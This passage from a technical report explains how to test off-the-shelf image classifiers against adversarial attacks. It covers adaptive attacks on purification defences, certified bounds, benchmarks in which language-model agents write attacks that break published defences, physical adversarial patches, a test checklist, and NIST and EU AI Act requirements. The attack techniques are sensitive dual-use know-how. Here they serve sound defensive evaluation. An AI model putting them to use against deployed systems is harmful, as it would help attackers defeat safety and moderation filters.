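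To attack the full system, a tester has to send the gradient back through every denoising step. Talluri reports that Kassis and co-workers showed in 2025 that earlier tests had computed this gradient wrongly, so the attacks were weaker than they appeared. With correct gradients and enough random runs, the measured robustness collapsed. Xiao and co-workers independently confirmed the result with their own tool.

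Earlier tests had also purified each attacked picture only once. Suppose a picture fools the system in 30% of runs. A test with one run would count it as safe 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. Taking a majority vote over many runs would stop that attacker, because most runs would give the right answer. Kassis and co-workers found that voting did not save the defence, so their attack pictures must have fooled the system in most runs.

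### Certified robustness, the bound from the other side

Certified methods, which prove that no permitted change can cause an error, supply the lower bound that attacks can't. For any model and budget,

$$\text{RA}_{\text{certified}}\;\le\;\text{RA}_{\text{true}}\;\le\;\text{RA}_{\text{measured}}$$

If a proof covers 40% of the pictures and the best attack leaves 60%, the true figure lies between them.

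A verifier computes the range of values that each part of the network can take when the picture varies within the budget. If the correct class stays ahead over the whole range, the picture is safe. But simple ranges don't capture how values move together. Suppose a pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, two units u and v both copy it, and the correct class leads by u − v + 0.1. The lead is always 0.1, so no attack exists. A verifier that treats the two units separately combines the lowest u with the highest v and gets 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it can't certify the picture. This error can build up from layer to layer. More exact methods reduce it but take far more computation.

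Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. The system makes many noisy copies of a picture, classifies each and returns the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues give 1,000 copies as a typical number. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and the top class wins at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half, no ℓ2 change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

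can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, R is 0.32. Reaching the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 takes a share of 97.7%.

The system can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the tester can be 99.9% sure only that p is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of 0.62. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 picture can have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, nearly three times that radius. More noise increases the radius but also makes the pictures harder to classify.

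The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to the classifier inside it. A team can smooth a standard downloaded model this way, but the model will probably do badly on noisy images unless someone has trained it on them.

The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on the model. For the provably robust MNIST network discussed earlier, it was only 0.64 points. That network is close to the best case, because its makers trained it to make its robustness provable and handwritten digits are easy. For the best random ensembles that Boytsov and colleagues built from standard classifiers, the adaptive attack shows that a correct proof could cover at most about 5% of the pictures, however high the AutoAttack score. With adversarially trained classifiers, the limit is 18% to 45%. For most other models, a wide gap could mean that the proof is loose or that the attacks are weak.

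Proofs can also be wrong if the software that produces them has errors. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a set of test problems that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Can AI agents write the attack?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which most teams that download a model don't have. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can build these attacks instead. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 cleaner versions from a training course for researchers. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to return attacked versions of the images. The agent breaks a defence if accuracy falls below half its original value.

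That threshold means even a perfect agent might not score 100%. If an adversarially trained model has 87% clean accuracy and a true robust accuracy of 50%, no valid attack can halve its accuracy.

The researchers led the agent through four tasks: run the defence on a picture, get a gradient from it, try a single FGSM step, and extend that to PGD. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published defences in the first round, completed them for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences, respectively. Most of its failures came before the attack began, often because the defence altered pictures with complicated code that the agent couldn't rewrite. In one case it invented a gradient that just added up the pixel values. When PGD followed a misleading gradient, the agent never identified the right fix, the step that most resembles the work of Athalye and of Tramèr.

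No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Some failures therefore reflect difficulty with old code more than difficulty with attacks. Giving a model a published attack on the same defence in its context didn't improve success much.

The later conference version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), adds a stronger model:

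| Agent | Published defences broken | Course exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| All agents combined | 37% | 87% |

The last row counts a defence as broken if any agent broke it, so it is an ensemble of attackers in the same sense as AutoAttack. Combining the agents added 7 points on the published defences, so weaker agents broke a few that Opus 4 did not. The two single agents score almost the same on the exercises but very differently on real code, so success on the exercises doesn't reliably predict usefulness on a downloaded model.

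The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first round, so a team could afford to run several agents on one model and keep whatever works, provided it checks the resulting images against the perturbation budget with separate code. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the model is robust, since the best group of agents in these tests still failed to break 63% of the published defences.

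These results all come from models released by mid-2025 and probably understate what current agents can do. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote attack algorithms that beat more than 30 existing methods, though the targets were language models, not image classifiers.

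## How should a team test an off-the-shelf model before using it?

No set of attacks can prove a model robust, so a team has to decide which attackers matter before it chooses its attacks. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. The team therefore needs to know who would gain from an error, what that person can see and change, and whether the weights of the model or its base are public. Anyone can download an off-the-shelf model, so an attacker can run every test below on the same file.

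### Start with the attacker

A company that wants to sort its own photographs by subject needs to measure a model's accuracy on those photographs, including blurred, dark and tilted ones. Nobody gains from a wrong label here, so robust accuracy at 4/255 is of almost no use to the team, and choosing an adversarially trained model would lower clean accuracy for no benefit. Robustness to attack matters if outsiders supply the photographs and profit from a particular label, as sellers on a marketplace might.

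Someone attacking a filter for uploaded pictures wants it to pass a forbidden picture. If an attack changes a picture's label from "violence" to "nudity" and the site bans both, the picture is still blocked, but ordinary robust accuracy counts an error. The test should therefore use forbidden pictures and count an attack as successful only when the filter lets one through.

An uploader can also fool a model with visible edits. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients. Since the study looked only at uncertain cases, it would have missed any attack that produced a confident wrong answer. A moderation team should test the model against both simple edits and white-box attacks.

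An attacker facing a physical camera can change the scene but can't set individual pixels. Researchers have fooled face recognition with printed spectacle frames and sign classifiers with black and white stickers. Real attempts are often cruder. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-verification service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. The attackers wanted unemployment benefits. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has a comparable financial reason to make a self-driving car misread a sign.

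A physical test needs printed objects, photographed from the distances and angles and in the light that the camera will meet. It also needs plain objects of the same size as controls, because any sticker hides part of what is behind it. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, included such controls in their digital tests. They optimised one patch against two object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and also tried it on a third, SSD. These are the detectors' scores on a standard photo set, as mean average precision, where 100 is perfect:

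| Patch on each object | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD (not used to make the patch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 60.1 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Grey | 58.9 | 47.0 | 56.9 |
| White | 53.8 | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Adversarial | 23.6 | 29.3 | 32.1 |

On SSD, the adversarial patch lowered the score 20 points more than a white patch did, so the pattern matters, not just the covering. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and filmed them indoors and outdoors, but they give only example pictures, without success rates. It is therefore unclear how much of the 20-point difference remains after printing, and a team with a camera would have to measure it on its own equipment.

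### A sequence of tests

Before the first run, the team should write down the lowest robust accuracy it would accept and the perturbation budget at which that minimum applies. Further attacks can only lower the measured accuracy, so the team can reject a model as soon as it falls below the minimum. Accepting a model takes more testing, because one that has stayed above the minimum so far could still fall below it under another attack.

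1. Measure clean accuracy on pictures from the real source, using the exact file and image preparation that will run in service. This matters for compressed models, which store their weights with fewer bits, because NIST warns that compression can add weaknesses that the original didn't have. Stop if the accuracy is too low for the job.

2. Add random noise within the largest budget of interest. If accuracy drops much, the model will fail on grainy pictures with no attacker involved, which is a reason to stop. If it holds, go on, because resistance to noise says little about resistance to attacks. For a harder version, Carlini and colleagues suggest taking about a hundred pictures and trying a few hundred thousand random changes on them.

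3. Run one strong gradient attack at several budgets. Targeted Auto-PGD is a good default, given its record in the 2020 evaluation. Use at least ten random starts, and include budgets below 1/255 when comparing standard models. Most of those will be near zero by 4/255, and a team that needs white-box robustness can reject them here.

4. Run the rest of an attack ensemble on the pictures that survived. Carlini and colleagues also recommend an attack that sees only the model's final label. It is slow, and black-box attacks can need over 100,000 queries per picture, but it still works on a model that rounds or hides its scores, which would hamper Square Attack. If these attacks break many pictures that the gradient attacks missed, suspect gradient masking and go to step 7.

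5. Try other norms and natural changes. For rotation and shifting, a tester can simply try every combination on a grid: 11 angles and 25 positions make 275 versions of each picture. Masked gradients can't hide errors from this search, because it doesn't use gradients. Stop if a change that the attacker could really make takes the model below the minimum.

6. Attack public models and give the resulting pictures to the candidate. The best surrogates are the candidate's own base and close relatives of it. If the team will keep its version private, the result estimates what an outsider could do without sending a single query. If the team will use the public file unchanged, the white-box figure already covers this attacker, and transfer serves only as a check on the earlier steps.

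7. Write an adaptive attack if the model has a defence, such as an input filter, a detector or a random choice, or if an earlier step suggested masking. For a random defence, first fix the random choice to one value. An attack that still fails is probably faulty. If there is no defence and no sign of masking, the team can stop at step 6.

A team that later fine-tunes the model has to start again from step 1.

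A team with many candidate models can use a quick screen to decide which to test first. Talluri describes an index of how well a model's features separate the classes, which is reportedly about 30 times faster than running attacks. Its rankings agree with AutoAttack's at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, so up to about one pair of models in ten can be in the wrong order. The original validation of the index covered only convolutional networks. Talluri's separate screen for gradient masking was right in 92% of the cases it flagged, but that figure doesn't show how many masked models it missed. Both screens can help set priorities, but neither replaces running the attacks.

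The sequence also doesn't test for backdoors. A publisher may have trained the model to give a chosen label whenever a certain mark appears in the image. NIST notes that some backdoors survive fine-tuning of the last few layers, and that users may be unable to find them by inspecting the weights as they could inspect source code. A team can reduce this risk by choosing a publisher whose training process it can check, and by verifying that the downloaded file is the one the publisher released.

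### Signs of a broken test

High robust accuracy can mean that the model is strong or that the test is broken. Several comparisons help to tell which, because an ideal attack could never fail them. PGD could copy FGSM by taking one large step. A white-box attacker could ignore the gradients and run any black-box attack. Every change permitted at 4/255 is also permitted at 8/255. Carlini and colleagues build most of their checks on this logic:

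| Check | Result of a sound test | Likely fault otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| PGD against FGSM | PGD causes more errors | Bad step size, a bug or misleading gradients |
| Gradient attack against black-box, transfer or random search | Very few pictures that only the weaker method breaks | Gradient masking |
| Larger budget | More errors | A flaw in the attack |
| Twice the iterations | Almost no new errors | The attack stopped too early |
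| Very large budget | Accuracy reaches zero | The attack doesn't work on this model |
| Same attack on a similar undefended model | The attack succeeds | The attack doesn't work at all |

If a check fails, the tester can plot the attack's loss at each step for one picture. The loss should improve at most steps. If it doesn't, a smaller step size may help. The tester can also look at the pictures on which only a black-box attack succeeds, since they may have something in common.

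The first check applies as long as the tester saves each picture the model gets wrong, because an iterative attack can find an error at step 12 and lose it again by step 40. Defenders sometimes dispute the check on this point. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), which broke a published defence called Sabre by fixing one line of code, includes a reply from Sabre's makers. They argue that an iterative attack must beat a one-step attack only if it stops changing a picture once the model gets it wrong. The usual implementations don't stop, but saving the picture has the same effect.

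Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) automated part of this work in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Their six indicators are computed while an attack runs, and each is linked to a fix. They tried the indicators on more than 15 models. Passing such checks is still weak evidence that a test is sound. Carlini and colleagues call their own list neither necessary nor sufficient, and expect some useless defences to pass all of it.

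### A study that fails the checks

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush fine-tuned three ImageNet networks on four datasets and attacked all twelve resulting models with random noise, FGSM and PGD, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. They report the highest and lowest accuracy for each attack. Four of the twelve models show the problems:

| Model | Unaltered | Noise, highest | Noise, lowest | FGSM, lowest | PGD, lowest |
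|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 50.8% | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 51.2% | 40.3% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 99.5% | 73.6% | 7.3% | 36.9% | 31.9% |
| MobileNet-V2, MNIST | 99.5% | 92.3% | 90.1% | 10.2% | 69.6% |

PGD left all twelve models above chance accuracy, even though its budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every picture the same grey. Standard CIFAR-10 networks fall to 0% at a sixteenth of that budget. FGSM lowered accuracy further than PGD on seven of the twelve models, by 59 points on the MobileNet. Random noise also lowered it further than PGD on four, but John and Behmanush don't explain how they scaled the noise, so that comparison may be biased against PGD.

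The highest accuracies under noise suggest a second fault, outside the attacks. The smallest budget, 0.001, is about a quarter of one step in an 8-bit image, so it should barely reduce a network's accuracy. Yet on all twelve models, the best accuracy under noise is between 7 and 49 points below clean accuracy. The attack code may have prepared the images differently from the code that measured clean accuracy. Running the attacks with a budget of zero would have tested this, because accuracy should then exactly equal clean accuracy.

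For DenseNet on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, the noise and FGSM results also match to the second decimal place at both the highest and the lowest accuracy. Results from two different attacks are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so the same results may have ended up in both tables.

John and Behmanush conclude that MobileNet defends well on MNIST, but FGSM cut the model's accuracy to 10.2%, and an attacker who can run PGD can also run FGSM. The results mostly show that the test needs to be fixed. They don't support choosing any of the three networks for its robustness, and they don't show that the three are equally weak.

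### What 1,000 pictures can show

Attacks are slow, so testers often use a sample of about 1,000 pictures. If a model keeps a share p of n pictures under attack, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% robust accuracy the margins are:

| Pictures | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

If a team tests two models on separate samples of 1,000 pictures, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of 4.4 points. Many models ranked next to each other on public leaderboards differ by less than that.

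Using the same pictures for both models usually narrows the margin, because only the pictures on which the models differ affect the comparison. Let b be the number that only the first model survives and c the number that only the second survives. The margin on the difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose the first model withstands attacks on 520 of 1,000 pictures and the second on 500. If 120 pictures fool only the second model and 100 fool only the first, the first model's 2-point lead has a margin of error of 2.9 points and could easily be chance. If those counts are 30 and 10, the margin is 1.2 points and the lead is probably real. The totals are the same in both cases, so the team should keep each model's result for every picture.

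When a team adds an attack to an ensemble, the model and the pictures stay the same, so the measured change in robust accuracy on those pictures has no sampling error. If the new attack breaks 4 more of the 1,000 pictures, robust accuracy on them falls by 0.4 percentage points. Sampling error applies only when the team generalises to other pictures, where the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 point. If the attack breaks no new pictures, the team can be 95% confident that it would newly break fewer than 0.3% of pictures from the same source.

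When a team picks the highest-scoring of many models, that score tends to overstate the model's robust accuracy. If ten models all have a robust accuracy of 50% and the team tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the highest score will be about 52.4% on average. Testing the chosen model again on new images gives a score without this bias.

These margins don't account for the possibility that the attacks were too weak. A result of 50% ± 3 describes accuracy under the attacks the team ran, and the true robust accuracy could still be zero.

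### What to report

A result is useful to someone else only if they can tell what it measures. NIST complains that results in this field are routinely impossible to compare, because different papers use different assumptions and methods. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, with the reason for each budget
- the exact model file, the image preparation and the clean accuracy
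- the number of pictures and how the team chose them
- each attack's software version, loss, step size, iterations and restarts
- robust accuracy against any of the attacks, counted picture by picture, with its margin of error
- the curve of accuracy against budget, extended until it reaches zero

The curve is needed because Scionis and colleagues found that which of two models ranks higher can change with the budget. The picture-by-picture count avoids a split result, in which one model looks better against attack X and the other against attack Y. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, well-tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates. The team should also save the attacked pictures so that separate code can check that they stay within the budget.

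### If the model fails

The simplest response is to try another model. An adversarially trained model will usually do better against the kind of change it was trained on but be somewhat less accurate on clean images. If no available model is good enough, the team can restrict what an attacker can do or reduce the harm an error causes.

Restricting inputs works best when the attacker has no control over them. An app that takes its own photographs is harder to attack with pixel-level noise than one that accepts any file, though a printed patch or a mask may still work. Filtering out attacked pictures is less promising. NIST cites a proof by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

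Query limits help only against attacks that need many queries. NIST says that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000. A cap of 50 a day would stretch a 1,000-query attack to 20 days, or to one day for someone with 20 accounts. If the team uses a public model unchanged, the cap hardly helps, because the attacker can prepare the picture on a private copy and upload it once. Query limits are more useful for a model that the team has fine-tuned and kept private, though they still don't stop transfer attacks.

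Human review can catch what the model misses, depending on which cases are reviewed. The phishing detector sent its uncertain cases to analysts, and an attacker can avoid that review by making the model confidently wrong. Reviewing a random sample as well closes part of that gap. If reviewers check 1% of uploads at random, someone who uploads 200 attacked pictures has an 87% chance of having at least one checked. That may be enough to catch a persistent spammer, but it would do little against someone who needs to succeed only once. When a single success is enough for the attacker, the decision shouldn't depend on the model's answer alone.

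### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's 2025 report classifies attacks and defences but deliberately leaves open how an organisation should decide whether to use a system in light of them, and it sets no pass mark. It says testing before deployment is worthwhile because closing off many attacks can leave only those that an attacker lacks the skill or patience to carry out. It also says that organisations may need safeguards beyond testing when they trust a model with high-stakes decisions, because most defences have no proof that they work.

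The EU's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Their instructions must state their accuracy. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, they must include measures against adversarial examples and against tampering with pretrained components.

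*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness, which often means how well a model performs when its inputs differ from its training data. Article 15 of the Act covers both, with faults and errors in one paragraph and deliberate attacks in another, so a team that reports only AutoAttack results has addressed only part of the article. Article 15 specifies no attack, norm, budget or minimum score, and it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The duty also applies to the whole system, so a leaderboard score for the downloaded model isn't enough to show compliance.

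These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products covered by Annex I. These dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

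The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component", a term that helps decide whether a system is high-risk. The system must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A camera that stops a machine before it hits someone could qualify, while one that only makes a production line more efficient would not. The Commission's planned guidelines must now cover Articles 8 to 15, so they may give more detail on what an "appropriate" level of robustness is. Until they do, a team has to justify its own choice of attacks, budgets and minimum accuracy.
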